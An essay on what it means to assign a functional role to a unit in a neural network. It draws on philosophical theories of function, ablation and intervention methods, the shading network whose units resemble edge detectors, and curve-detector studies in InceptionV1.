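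Applying this to a neural network means treating training as the selecting process. Training changes each weight w by a small multiple of −∂L/∂w, where L is the network's error on the training examples. For a weight leading into a unit with activation a,

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂a · ∂a/∂w

The factor ∂L/∂a is the rate at which the error changes as the unit's activation rises. Each change to the unit's incoming weights therefore depends on how its activation affects the error, and a trained unit has its present weights partly because of those effects. This fits Wright's condition that an item is there because of what it does.

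The fit with Millikan's definition is looser, because ordinary training adjusts a single network and does not run rival versions against one another. We could count each adjusted network as a slightly altered copy of the previous one, or adopt a weaker theory of selected functions that requires no rivals, only that an effect helped to preserve the trait. Either way, saying that "training selected the unit for detecting wheels" extends a theory about organisms to a process it was not designed for.

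Cummins objected to the historical approach even for organisms. Many single-celled freshwater organisms have a contractile vacuole, a small structure that expels excess water. Marine species have it too, although their problem is losing water. He took this as a sign that the vacuole's function does not affect whether it is produced. He argued that mutation produces genetic plans and natural selection can only discard some of them. Millikan replies that nothing has a single cause. If a trait made the difference between life and death for some ancestors, it helps to explain why their descendants, and so the trait, exist today. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* also argues, against Cummins, that what a structure does can help to explain its presence in evolved organisms. Cummins's objection has less force against neural networks, because training, unlike mutation, changes a unit according to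 its effects on the error. It still applies to whatever remains of the initial random weights.

Selected functions allow for malfunction. In Millikan's example, a deaf ear still has the function of enabling hearing. Contributions in Cummins's sense don't allow for malfunction, which Millikan illustrates with the rain cycle. Clouds contribute rain, but a cloud that produces none has not malfunctioned. If training shaped a unit to excite a car unit when wheels are present, we could call its response to a clock a failure. Some philosophers build a theory of content on this idea, which a later section discusses. The disadvantage of selected functions is that the evidence for them lies in the network's training history. Two networks could reach identical weights by different routes that give the same unit different selected functions, and no experiment on the finished networks would reveal the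 difference.

The last sense of "functional role" comes from computer science. A researcher proposes an algorithm, a series of steps with intermediate variables, and claims that a unit plays the role of one of those variables. To test this, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces the unit's activation with its value from a run on another input, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the theory behind it, causal abstraction.

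The XOR network shows what such a test can distinguish. Here are two algorithms for XOR:

- Subtraction: compute the sum of the inputs and the variable "both", which is 1 if both inputs are on. Output the sum minus twice "both".
- Logic: compute "either", which is 1 if at least one input is on, and "both". Output 1 if "either" is 1 and "both" is 0, and otherwise output 0.

The two algorithms give the same answers, and each has a variable that matches h₁ on every input. The researcher can test them by running the network on (1, 0) with h₁ set to 1, its value on (1, 1). The output is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. Subtraction predicts −1 and logic predicts 0, so the result supports subtraction. But if the researcher reads any output above 0.5 as "yes" and anything else as "no", −1 and 0 both mean "no", and both algorithms match the network on every possible swap of h₁. Which algorithm the unit belongs to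 therefore depends on how finely the researcher reads the output.

Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses an equivalence class when the available experiments cannot tell them apart. On the coarse reading, the two XOR algorithms form such a class. Joshi and colleagues give the practical example of a language model refusing harmful requests. If changing the activations in one layer changes how often the model refuses, a researcher may conclude that this intervention affects refusal under the conditions tested. The result does not establish that the layer contains the refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work against new ways of tricking the model.

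### What interpretability researchers mean by a role

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with co-authors from many of the field's research groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) treat a network as carrying out an algorithm whose steps belong to different components. They describe the field's aim as finding the function of each component. Function in this sense combines a component's contribution with its place in an algorithm. They say a description of a component's functional role can give either what causes it to activate or what happens after it activates, or "preferably" both.

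A description of what causes a unit to fire is not enough to pick out its role. "It fires when both inputs are on" fully describes what causes h₁ to fire, but it applies equally to the AND and XOR networks. A description of the effect alone is not enough either. If we replace h₁ in the AND network with the neuron max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), which fires only if both inputs are off, firing still raises the output by 1, but the network now computes NOR, which is 1 when both inputs are 0. We can tell the three networks apart only if we describe both the cause and the effect.

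Their more permissive wording makes sense for work in progress. Sharkey and colleagues regard all such descriptions as hypotheses that need testing, and complain that researchers in the field have often presented hypotheses as conclusions. A description of the inputs that activate a unit can be a good first step towards identifying its role, even if it does not determine that role.

Their survey of methods also distinguishes direct effects from indirect ones. A direct effect passes straight from a component to the output, as with h₁, whose outgoing weight is 1 in one network and −2 in the other. An indirect effect passes through later components, and measuring it requires an intervention such as ablation or a swap. A variant called path patching changes only what one component sends to one other component. It can therefore test a claim like "this wheel unit excites that car unit", whereas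 ablating the wheel unit changes all of that unit's effects at once.

Swaps have a limitation too, because they cannot locate information that both prompts share. In one of the review's examples, a researcher runs a language model on a prompt about the capital of France and inserts activations from a run on the capital of Italy. If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, those activations carry whatever distinguishes the two questions. But the swap cannot show where the model represents that the answer is a city, because that information is the same in both runs.

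Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, take a unit's function to be its contribution to the network's output. When a unit activates on trees, they ask whether the correlation is spurious or the unit has a causal role. Papers that label units from their top-activating examples often use "function" to mean only the mapping from inputs to the unit's activation. Much of the disagreement over whether a picture gives a unit's function comes from this ambiguity, but some of it remains even when the meaning is specified.

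### Redundant units and silent units

If a unit's role is the change that follows from removing it, spare parts are a problem. Suppose a network contains two copies of h₁, called a and b, and computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b)

At input (1, 1), both copies of the AND unit, a and b, equal 1, and the network outputs 1. The output stays 1 if either copy is ablated alone, but drops to 0 if both are. Ablating one unit at a time would therefore suggest that neither copy has a role, even though the network can compute AND only through these two units.

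Cummins discusses the same problem with kidneys. His left kidney removes waste from his blood, yet he would survive without it because the right one would suffice. He concludes that a part can have a function without being necessary. He then considers the objection that only the pair has the function, and imagines that scientists had at first known only of the left kidney. If only the pair had the function, everything they said about the left kidney's function would have been false just because there was another kidney they had not found. That would be odd, since they would have correctly described what the left kidney does.

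The definition of function as contribution handles the case, because it requires an adequate explanation of the system's ability, not proof that the ability would disappear without the unit. But even if a unit doesn't have to be necessary to have a role, the definition must not give a role to every idle unit. Joint ablation can help distinguish idle units from units with spares. Removing a and b together changes the output, whereas removing an idle unit makes no difference, whichever other units we remove with it. However, there are many combinations to test. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and the relevant group of spares may be larger than two.

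Real networks probably contain such spare units. Bau and colleagues found that many concepts matched several units in a layer. In a network that generates pictures of kitchens, one unit tended to be active when the picture contained a large window, but the network also drew windows without that unit. They suggest that other units could take over the task.

A unit that never fires on the researcher's dataset may still fire on other inputs. Millikan points out that an analysis of a system's abilities covers possible inputs as well as actual ones, so the analyst has to say which inputs count. A unit that responds only to a rare road sign could have an important role in a network for driving, even if the sign never occurs in the test images. If a unit cannot fire on any input that counts, it contributes nothing to the abilities we are explaining, so it has no role in them.

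A defender of selected functions might say that such a unit still has a function if it was useful earlier in training, just as a deaf ear still has the function of hearing. Cummins would deny this, because on his account something whose function is to pump must be able to pump. The two accounts explain different things, since the unit's past usefulness may help to explain its weights but not what the network can do now.

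Silent units are also a problem for Wright's definition. If a neuron's weighted sum is negative on every training example, its activation is zero, and so are the gradients of its incoming and outgoing weights. Training then leaves the neuron unchanged, unless a separate rule shrinks all the weights. The neuron keeps its weights because it is silent, and it is silent because of those weights, so Wright's two conditions would give it the function of being silent. *Functional explanation* argues that requiring an item to be there because of what it does is too weak to exclude mere effects, and this case supports that argument. Millikan's definition avoids the problem by requiring that the effect gave the trait an advantage over rivals.

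Being silent on a particular input, by contrast, can matter a great deal. The XOR network gives the right answer at (1, 0) partly because h₁ is zero there. Zero-ablation cannot show this, since it sets h₁ to the value it already has, but a swap that sets h₁ to 1 changes the output from 1 to −1. Researchers who use only zero-ablation will therefore miss whatever a unit contributes by not firing.

### Which capacity the role is relative to

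On Cummins's definition, a part has a function only relative to some ability of the whole that we want to explain. Millikan uses a washing machine to show how much the analyst has to supply. The machine can clean clothes, rattle the dishes in a cupboard and warm the room, and its parts contribute to all three. Even if we choose to explain cleaning, we must still specify what counts as an allowable input (someone could pour in hot water from a bucket) and what conditions the machine operates in, because nothing in the machine itself determines these.

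This account may let too many effects count as functions. Cummins had himself objected to earlier theories that, for any effect of a part, we can find some activity of the whole to which it contributes. He tests his own account on the body's ability to produce a "circulatory noise", with the heart supplying the throb. He replies that an analysis is interesting to the extent that the parts' abilities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind from it, so that the organisation of the parts helps explain the ability of the whole. By this standard, analysing a noise into component noises is of little interest. He accepts that whether it is appropriate to talk about functions then becomes a matter of degree.

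By that standard, h₁ has a more interesting role in the XOR network than in the AND network. If we explain the AND network's ability by citing a neuron that computes AND, the network's organisation adds almost nothing to the explanation. No part of the XOR network computes XOR, so we have to explain how addition and cancellation work together.

A unit's role depends on which ability is being explained, but it is not arbitrary. Once the researcher has fixed the ability, the inputs and the conditions, experiments can settle whether the unit contributes. Researchers should therefore name the ability when they report a role, since calling a unit "important" is incomplete without it. The task that training rewarded is a natural default, which makes selected functions useful even to someone mainly interested in how the network works. Neander (2017) makes a similar case for biology in *Functional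 analysis and the species design*. She argues that physiologists and neurophysiologists rely on a notion of normal, proper function, rather than Cummins's original notion, when they explain how bodies and brains operate.

The default does not always work, because researchers also want to explain abilities that the network was not trained for. Bau and colleagues studied how an attacker can make a classifier mistake a ski resort for a bedroom by altering the photograph imperceptibly. The attack lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas. These units help explain why the attack works, although training did not select them for making the classifier easy to fool.

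### Removing units from a classifier and a generator

The same researchers measured what units contribute in VGG-16, a full-sized image classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They studied the 512 units of its last convolutional layer. A separate network marked the parts of each image that contained each of 1,825 concepts, and the researchers labelled each unit with the concept that overlapped most with the parts where the unit fires most strongly. This label is an input-side description. To find out what the units contribute, they set activations to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one class from all the others.

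For the class "ski resort", the four units whose removal reduced accuracy the most were labelled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing all four lowered accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Units removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
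| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

They repeated this for every class. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. They ranked the units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on separate validation images, so the result does not come from choosing units that happened to matter for the validation images.

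The table also shows why the choice of capacity matters. The same 20 units are nearly indispensable for recognising ski resorts but have little effect on average accuracy over all the classes. However, that average can hide large losses in individual classes. Ski resorts are one class in 365, so losing them entirely could lower the average by at most 0.27 points. The actual drop was 0.7 points, so accuracy on other classes fell too, and it may have fallen sharply for a few of them.

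Bau and colleagues conclude that the units in this layer do not detect objects spuriously, because each unit is important for a particular set of classes. The ablations establish that the units contribute, but the claim that the snow unit contributes by detecting snow also relies on the unit's label. This claim is plausible for ski resorts, but a unit that also responded to white walls could produce the same drop. A direct test would check whether ablating the unit does the most damage on photographs that contain snow. Ablation can also put a network into a state it never reached in training, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks may then behave in unusual ways.

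In their experiments on image generators, which turn a list of random numbers into a picture, a tree unit is active before there is any tree to detect. Its label therefore describes what tends to appear in the output when the unit is active. This is only a correlation, since the unit could be active when trees appear without helping to produce them. The evidence that tree units do help comes from the ablation experiment described earlier, which removed more than half of the tree pixels from generated pictures of churches.

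The rest of each picture remained realistic, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. So the units contributed fairly specifically to trees, and the network seems to compute parts of a building that the finished picture does not show. The door units had almost no effect in the sky but worked especially well on top of an existing window, and the size and style of the new door depended on where it was added. These units are therefore better described as raising the chance of a door where the rest of the layer already makes one suitable than as drawing a door.

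### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations

If nearly all of a neuron's effect on the output came from the inputs that excite it most, a picture of those inputs would at least show when the neuron matters. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured whether it does. They took ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, ablated its channels one at a time and recorded the change on each image in a standard validation set. For neuron k and image x, they define the neuron's impact as

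Iₖ(x) = (ΔAccₖ(x) − ΔLₖ(x)) / 2

ΔAccₖ(x) is the accuracy the network gains on x from having the neuron, as a fraction of its total accuracy over the dataset. ΔLₖ(x) is the corresponding change in the loss, a measure of error, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive impact means the neuron helps with that image. They then ranked the images by how strongly they activate the neuron and measured what share of the total impact, ignoring signs, comes from the top-ranked images. If all images mattered equally, the top 10 per cent would account for 10 per cent of the impact.

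| Share of images, from the top | Share of impact, average over all layers | First layer | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.258% | 0.054% | 0.319% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.52% | 0.319% | 2.007% |
| 2% | 10.22% | 2.743% | 13.59% |
| 10% | 31.42% | 12.42% | 39.38% |
| 50% | 77.46% | 55.23% | 84.55% |

The strongest activations matter more than others. The top 15 images have between eight and nine times the impact of an average image, but there are so few of them that over 99 per cent of the impact comes from other images. This is a serious problem for two popular labelling methods the paper examines, which base their labels on the top 15 or 100 images.

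A unit's weaker activations can have a different cause from its strong ones. Neuron 136, in the last group of layers, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower activations it responds to dog-like animals. A set of the photographs that activate it most would show only the skiing. Neuron 140 is more uniform, but it responds to different kinds of birds at different levels of activation.

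The measure counts every effect, so it does not quite capture functional role. A neuron accumulates impact by slightly raising the loss on thousands of unrelated images, just as it would by slightly lowering it. On Cummins's account, an effect is part of a unit's function only if it helps to explain an ability of the network, and some of these small effects may be interference that harms performance. The top images could therefore account for a larger share of the neuron's useful contribution than the table suggests. Ablating neurons one at a time also misses the contributions of redundant ones. Even so, anyone who treats the top images as a full account of a neuron's role would need to show that the remaining impact is mostly interference, and neuron 136 makes that hard to assume.

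Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron by a weighted sum of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", fitted to the neuron's entire range of activations. To test a description, they use it to predict the neuron's activations on new images, replace the real activations with the predictions, and measure how well this preserves the network's output. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high on this test as those of earlier methods. The test gives most weight to errors that affect the output, which is an improvement on checking the top images. But a description can score well by predicting the activation accurately, without stating what the activation does. "Both inputs are on" predicts h₁ perfectly, so it would get the maximum score in both the AND network and the XOR network.

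## Units that look like edge detectors but compute surface curvature

Someone designed the AND and XOR networks to share a neuron. Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski, two neuroscientists then at Johns Hopkins University, found a similar gap between what drives a unit and what it contributes in a trained network. The network estimated how a surface curves from the shading in an image. Many of its units responded to light much like the brain cells that neuroscientists usually call edge or bar detectors, although the training images contained no edges or bars.

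Sejnowski and Lehky first described the network in a course chapter, *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing* (1987). They then published a short article in *Nature*, *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988), and a longer paper in 1990.

### Naming a cell after its best stimulus

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported in 1962 that single neurons in a cat's visual cortex respond better to bars and edges at a particular angle than to spots of light. According to Sejnowski and Lehky, researchers have generally assumed ever since that the function of these neurons is to detect the boundaries of objects.

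The vocabulary is still in use. *Vision* (2025) calls a neuron in the retina or in V1, the primary visual cortex, a feature detector for whichever stimulus makes it respond most strongly. It also gives a simple model in which the response of many such neurons is a weighted sum of the light in a small region, passed through a function that can resemble ReLU, plus spontaneous activity and noise. The region and its pattern of weights are the neuron's receptive field. On this model, a V1 neuron is much like an artificial one.

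Sejnowski and Lehky had reasons to doubt that the name "edge detector" describes a cell's function. Boundaries are rare in images, yet most cells in the visual cortex respond best to bars and edges. These cells also respond, more weakly, to texture and to gradual changes in brightness. If later stages of the brain use those weaker responses, the name leaves out much of what the cells do.

### A network that reads shading

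At any point on a surface, we can measure how sharply the surface bends along each line through that point. The largest and smallest values are called the principal curvatures, and they occur along lines that meet at right angles. A cylinder is flat along its length and curved around it, while a ball curves equally in every direction. The principal curvatures are hard to recover from an image because shading also depends on where the light comes from and how the surface is tilted.

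The researchers generated 2,000 images of matte paraboloids, which are smooth domes and bowls. The images varied in light direction, the two principal curvatures, their orientation and the position of the surface's centre. A dome lit from one side can look like a bowl lit from the other, so they always placed the light above, and they gave both curvatures the same sign. They left out sharp boundaries, which made shading the only cue.

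The network had 122 input units in two overlapping hexagonal grids of 61. Units in one grid fired when the centre of their patch was brighter than the surround, and units in the other fired when it was darker. The researchers built in these receptive fields by hand, and cells in the retina have the same kind. The units respond to the second derivative of brightness (how fast the change in brightness is changing), which partly compensates for differences in the direction of the light.

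The researchers also chose what the 24 output units should report. They arranged these units in four rows and six columns:

- The columns stood for different orientations of the surface's curvature.
- The top two rows stood for the smaller principal curvature, one row for convex surfaces and one for concave.
- The bottom two rows did the same for the larger principal curvature.

Each output unit responded to a broad range of orientations, so the orientation could be determined only from the pattern of activity across a row of units. In colour vision, the relative activity of three broadly tuned types of receptor similarly distinguishes a great many colours. The units coded curvature more crudely, because they were tuned only to values around +8 and −8, and these two ranges did not overlap.

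The network had 27 hidden units between its inputs and outputs, and their weights started at small random values. Training adjusted the weights slightly after each of about 40,000 image presentations. After training, the network's outputs had an average correlation of 0.9 with the correct values. The network also performed well on new images.

### What drives the hidden units and what they drive

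Most of the hidden units had oriented receptive fields, with excitatory regions beside inhibitory ones, like those of simple cells in V1. Spots or bars of light on the excitatory regions tended to activate these units. A physiologist who recorded a unit's responses to the usual stimuli would have had good reason to call it a bar detector.

The outgoing weights suggested different roles. Some units' weights varied strongly across the columns of the output grid but little across its rows, so these units mainly supplied information about the orientation of the curvature. Other units had different weights for the convex rows than for the concave rows. One of these strongly inhibited the outputs for convex surfaces, and its weights varied little with orientation. A few units, with circular receptive fields, had different weights for the rows representing the larger curvature than for those representing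 the smaller, and seemed to carry information about the relative size of the two curvatures.

Lehky and Sejnowski call the connections from a neuron to later stages its projective field, by analogy with the receptive field. The chapter shows both fields in one diagram per hidden unit, with white squares for excitatory weights and black squares for inhibitory ones. A researcher can therefore look at the projective field in a picture too. It was easy to read here because the researchers already knew what each output unit stood for.

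Training from different random weights always produced the same three types, though the details of the receptive fields varied. About 20 hidden units were enough for the best performance. Surplus units developed no pattern of connections, and removing them made no difference. Some receptive fields were irregular, and the chapter warns that groups of units may carry information not apparent from any one of them.

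Lehky and Sejnowski distinguish feature detectors from parameter filters. A feature detector signals whether something is present. The network's convexity units were feature detectors because they indicated which of two kinds of surface the image showed, but they detected convexity rather than a bar. A parameter filter has a graded response that, together with the responses of other units, helps to specify a continuous quantity such as the orientation of a curve.

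The output units are an even clearer case, because the researchers themselves specified that these units should represent curvature. Yet when the researchers tested them with bars, the units had preferred orientations, responded equally well wherever the bar fell in the receptive field, and were inhibited by bars that were too long. Some complex cells in V1 behave in the same way.

### From "responds best to bars" to "is for detecting bars"

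The usual inference runs as follows:

1. This unit responds more strongly to bars than to anything else.
2. A unit's function is to detect whatever it responds to most strongly.
3. So this unit's function is to detect bars.

Many of the hidden units have oriented receptive fields, so it is plausible that they respond most strongly to bars. But even where they do, their function is not to detect bars, because the network uses them to estimate surface curvature. It is therefore not a general rule that a unit's function is to detect whatever it responds to most strongly.

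A unit that reads three neighbouring pixels shows how this can happen. Call their brightnesses b₁, b₂ and b₃, each between 0 and 1, and let the unit compute

L = −b₁ + 2b₂ − b₃

| Brightness of the three pixels | What the strip looks like | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | Steady ramp | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 | Gentle highlight | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.2 | Sharper highlight | 0.6 |
| 0, 1, 0 | White bar on black | 2 |

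No input gives a higher value than the white bar, so by the usual rule this is a bar detector. But suppose that the unit only ever receives smooth highlights, whose brightness at position x is c − kx², with the pixels at −1, 0 and 1. Then

L = −(c − k) + 2c − (c − k) = 2k

The unit's activation is exactly proportional to k, which says how sharply the brightness curves. Later units could use every value of L to estimate k without ever receiving a bar. The bar is simply the input at which this measurement is largest. (The curvature of the brightness is not yet the curvature of the surface, so the real network has to combine many such measurements.)

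The rule fails on each of the main philosophical accounts of function. On Cummins's account, the unit's function is what it contributes to computing curvature. On accounts that define function by selection, the unit's function cannot be detecting bars, because training never included any. At most, the bars identify a maximum of the mathematical function from inputs to activation.

It is coherent to describe the units as signalling how bar-like a patch is, with the network then using that signal as evidence of curvature. It is equally accurate to call a bar an extreme case of curved shading, and the only reason to prefer the first wording is that physiologists happen to test cells with bars. "Detect" is also misleading, because the units fire throughout training on images that contain no bars. If their function were to detect bars, all of those responses would be false alarms, yet the network's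 accuracy depends on them.

### Is the example too special?

The network is too small to show how often strong responses mislead researchers about the units of a modern network, or of a brain. But one counterexample refutes a general rule, and whatever the network's size, this one requires only that a unit's strongest stimulus lies outside its normal range of inputs and that later units use its weaker responses. In ResNet-50, a far larger network, Oikarinen and Weng also found that most of a neuron's impact comes from images that activate it well below the top of its range.

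The study also does not establish that V1 computes curvature. Sejnowski and Lehky claim only that cells with these receptive fields could have functions other than detecting contours, and they suggest testing real cells with shaded, curved surfaces. They cite evidence that people can judge local shape from shading, though only approximately, and note that people also use outlines. The function of V1 is still debated. *What are the functions of primary visual cortex (V1)?* (2026) discusses the proposal that vision away from the centre of gaze serves mainly to choose where to look next, not to recognise objects. If so, a cell that responds best to a bar in peripheral vision might contribute to an eye movement.

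A more serious worry is that the researchers wrote the output code themselves. They could read a hidden unit's role from its outgoing weights because they knew what each output unit meant. They also arranged the output grid by orientation, sign and size, and the three types of hidden unit match that arrangement. With another layout, such as one based on curvature along fixed horizontal and vertical lines, training might have given the hidden units different roles.

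This worry limits the method more than it weakens the conclusion about bars. In a deep network, most units send their output to other units that nobody has explained yet, so their outgoing weights are no easier to interpret than their incoming ones. A researcher would have to work back from the final output or explain both layers together. But the hidden units' receptive fields came from training, and the images would still have contained no bars if the output code had been different.

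The projective field may not have been needed. Anyone who knew that the network estimated curvature from smooth shading would have hesitated to call its units bar detectors. Receptive fields can also provide some information about a task. In *Receptive Fields for the Determination of Textured Surface Inclination*, Turner and Salganicoff (1989) trained a network to judge the slant of textured surfaces. Its hidden layer formed a new class of receptive field, which they offered as a prediction about the cortex.

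Knowing the task would have prevented the worst mistake, but that is already knowledge about the output of the network as a whole, and it does not determine each unit's role. Units for orientation and units for convexity could both have oriented receptive fields, and their outgoing weights distinguished them. A researcher could instead have compared each unit's activation with the known curvatures of the training images. If a unit's activation rose and fell with convexity, this would suggest a role, but only its connections or an ablation could confirm that later units used it as a measure of convexity.

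### Robinson's more pessimistic conclusion

David Robinson, who studied eye movements at Johns Hopkins, doubted that looking at single neurons from either side would reveal much. His main example was a region of the brainstem where three commands for moving the eyes come together: one for following a moving target, one for compensating for head movements, and one for jumping to a new target. Robinson, in *Information Processing to Create Eye Movements*, gives the firing rate of a neuron in this region as

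R = R₀ + r_p E_p + r_v E_v + r_s E_s

Here R₀ is a background rate, and E_p, E_v and E_s are the eye velocities specified by the pursuit, head-movement and jump commands. The coefficients r_p, r_v and r_s differ from neuron to neuron, seemingly at random. Robinson and a colleague trained a network on the same problem from random weights, and its hidden units mixed the commands in the same way.

Two such neurons might have coefficients of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 for the first, and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 for the second. Their sum carries all three commands at full strength, as the neurons controlling the eye muscles require. Judged by its strongest response, the first neuron is a "pursuit neuron", but it also carries half of the jump command. The projective field does not distinguish the two neurons, because both send their signals to the same place with the same weight. Each neuron's coefficients make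 sense only in combination with those of the others.

Robinson generalised this in *Implications of neural networks for how we think about brain function* (1992). He wrote that hidden units contain "bits and scraps of signals" that give only obscure hints about what a network does. He expected single units to become harder to interpret as tasks become more complex, and concluded that trying to explain a real neural network cell by cell is futile. He was equally sceptical about working down from the function of the whole system, because we can learn very little about how its neurons will behave from an elegant mathematical description of the system. His argument counts against the idea that knowing a network's task is enough to explain its units.

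His conclusion seems too strong for the shading network, where most units fell into intelligible types once the researchers had examined both their inputs and their outputs. But this was a very favourable case, because those units fed directly into an output code that people had designed. Robinson's eye-movement example does not quite show that explanation fails either. The equation, together with the sum at the muscles, explains the neurons well, but we cannot expect a short name for each neuron to describe its role.

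### Measuring both sides of a neuron

Robinson thought the technology did not yet exist to test how small groups of real cells process signals together. Neuroscientists can now partly test this by stimulating a chosen cell and recording from many others.

Asari and Meister (2014), in *The Projective Field of Retinal Bipolar Cells*, injected current into single bipolar cells of the salamander retina. These cells pass signals from the light receptors towards the ganglion cells, the retina's output cells. The bipolar cells' receptive fields averaged 0.16 mm across, but each cell influenced ganglion cells over a region averaging 0.42 mm across. The same bipolar cell could excite some ganglion cells and suppress others through intervening inhibitory cells. Asari and Meister count such indirect influences as part of a cell's projective field, so the term covers more than the cell's outgoing connections.

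They also found that the projective field could change. Light in distant parts of the visual field strengthened a bipolar cell's effects on some types of ganglion cell and weakened its effects on others. In the shading network, by contrast, each unit's outgoing weights stayed the same after training. A full account of a bipolar cell would have to cover its effects under various conditions, which no single map of its outputs can show.

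The effects of some retinal cells are hard to guess from their best stimulus. *The Projective Field of a Retinal Amacrine Cell* (2011) describes a cell type that responds to darkening in a small region. Stimulating one of these cells makes nearby ganglion cells less sensitive to light and more distant ones more sensitive, without changing the timing of their responses. The cell seems to adjust how other cells respond rather than signal dark spots to them, although "detector of dark spots" would be a reasonable name based on its receptive field.

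In the cortex, the same tuning can be compatible with opposite effects, so a neuron's receptive field alone does not show which effect it has. An inhibitory neuron that responds best to vertical lines might suppress other cells that prefer vertical lines, or cells that prefer horizontal ones. *Feature-specific inhibitory connectivity augments the accuracy of cortical representations* reports that stimulating one kind of inhibitory cell in mice mainly suppressed cells with the same preference as the stimulated cells.

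Excitatory neurons can also suppress the cells around them. *Efficient coding in biophysically realistic excitatory-inhibitory spiking networks* describes experiments in which stimulating one such neuron in V1 lowered the firing of neighbours with similar tuning. Oldenburg, Handy and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile this result with an experiment in which stimulating just 20 neurons could drive a mouse's behaviour, which suggests that the circuit amplifies signals. It is also uncertain how widely similarly tuned neurons compete, a question that *Single cell optogenetic perturbations reveal stimulus dependent network interactions* (2025) raises for animals such as ferrets, whose visual cortex groups such neurons into columns.

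A label based on what a unit responds to sometimes holds up downstream. In the fruit fly, neurons of a type called LC6 respond selectively to looming objects, which expand as if approaching. *Spatial readout of visual looming in the central brain of Drosophila* reports that two types of cell that receive LC6 signals also respond to looming. However, these cells preferred looming objects in particular places, which the researchers had not expected from the anatomy. "Looming detector" was therefore a good start, and recording from the next stage added the preference for location.

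A neuron can have a very clear preferred stimulus without playing a larger part in what the animal does. The Transmitter's *Null and Noteworthy* reports an experiment that activated a subset of selectively tuned neurons in the visual cortex of mice. The brain areas that use visual signals to guide behaviour gave these neurons no extra weight, at least when the mice were perceiving objects.

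## How the curve detectors of an image classifier were explained

In an artificial network, researchers can read every connection into and out of a unit, which is much harder in a retina. A group at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata spent months using this access to study ten units in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes them as probably the best characterised neurons in the network. The group used both feature visualisation and weight analysis on these units, so we can see what each method contributed.

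The ten units are in an early layer called mixed3b. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries at one orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. It fires more if the two sides of the curve have different colours, and slightly more if small lines meet the curve at right angles. InceptionV1 was trained to classify photographs, not to find curves.

Olah and colleagues chose to study curve detectors because researchers disagreed about which features neural networks contain. Most accepted that early layers have edge detectors, but many doubted reports of units that detect ears or faces. Curves are only slightly more complex than edges, and curve detectors are close enough to the input for researchers to trace every connection back to the pixels.

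### Seven kinds of evidence

"Zoom In" gives seven arguments that these units detect curves. Four are about what activates the units, two about how the network builds them, and one about how later units use them.

| Evidence | Finding | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images optimised to make the units fire contain curves | What activates the units |
| Dataset examples | The photographs that activate a unit most contain curves at the expected orientation | What activates the units |
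| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate a unit only near its orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly | What activates the units |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one unit gradually stops firing and the next one starts | What activates the units |
| Feature implementation | The incoming weights form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves | How the network builds them |
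| Handwritten circuits | Units with weights that the researchers wrote themselves behave much like the originals | How the network builds them |
| Feature use | Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use the curve units as expected | How later units use them |

The first four arguments compare inputs with activations, whereas the evidence about how the curve detectors are built comes from inside the network. Both kinds of evidence concern g, the function from the input to the unit. Only the last row concerns h, the function from the unit to the output.

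Olah and colleagues draw three conclusions about g: curves cause the units to fire, each unit responds to a different orientation, and any other stimuli that activate the units are rare or have weaker effects. They acknowledge that their arguments do not rule out a rare second kind of stimulus, and that they do not understand what many of the smaller weights do.

### Causality, generality and purity

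The group then published a follow-up article about the units' behaviour. Rohin Shah, who summarised the research in the Alignment Newsletter, estimated that it spent about 7,000 words on just ten neurons. Much of it is about one of them, 3b:379. The article notes that it is fairly easy to show that strong firing reliably indicates a curve, and separates this from four more contentious claims:

- Causality: the curve makes the unit fire, not something that tends to accompany curves.
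- Generality: the unit responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture, and over a wide range of radii.
- Purity: the unit has no meaningful secondary function.
- Family: together, the units cover all orientations.

Causality matters because many of the photographs that activate 3b:379 most strongly are of clocks, so someone who saw only these photographs might call it a clock detector. Its feature visualisations show curves instead, even when they are optimised with a diversity term.

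The researchers also examined what caused 3b:379 to activate on individual photographs. Each earlier unit contributes its activation multiplied by its weight to the sum that 3b:379 computes before ReLU. They weighted the earlier units by the absolute values of these products and computed an image that activates this combination. For photographs that activate 3b:379, the resulting images showed curves.

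In the article's definition of purity, a unit's "function" is the kind of stimulus it responds to. The researchers tested for a secondary function by looking at more inputs for a second kind of stimulus that activated the unit. A unit could be pure in this sense even if later units used its activation for two unrelated purposes.

### Whether the visualisation was typical

The researchers observed that people tend to assume a unit fires strongly for images like its visualisation and gradually less for images that resemble it less. But a unit might behave differently at lower activations, or it might respond weakly to a second kind of stimulus as well as to imperfect versions of the first. For example, neuron 136 in ResNet-50 responds most strongly to skiing and less strongly to dog-like animals.

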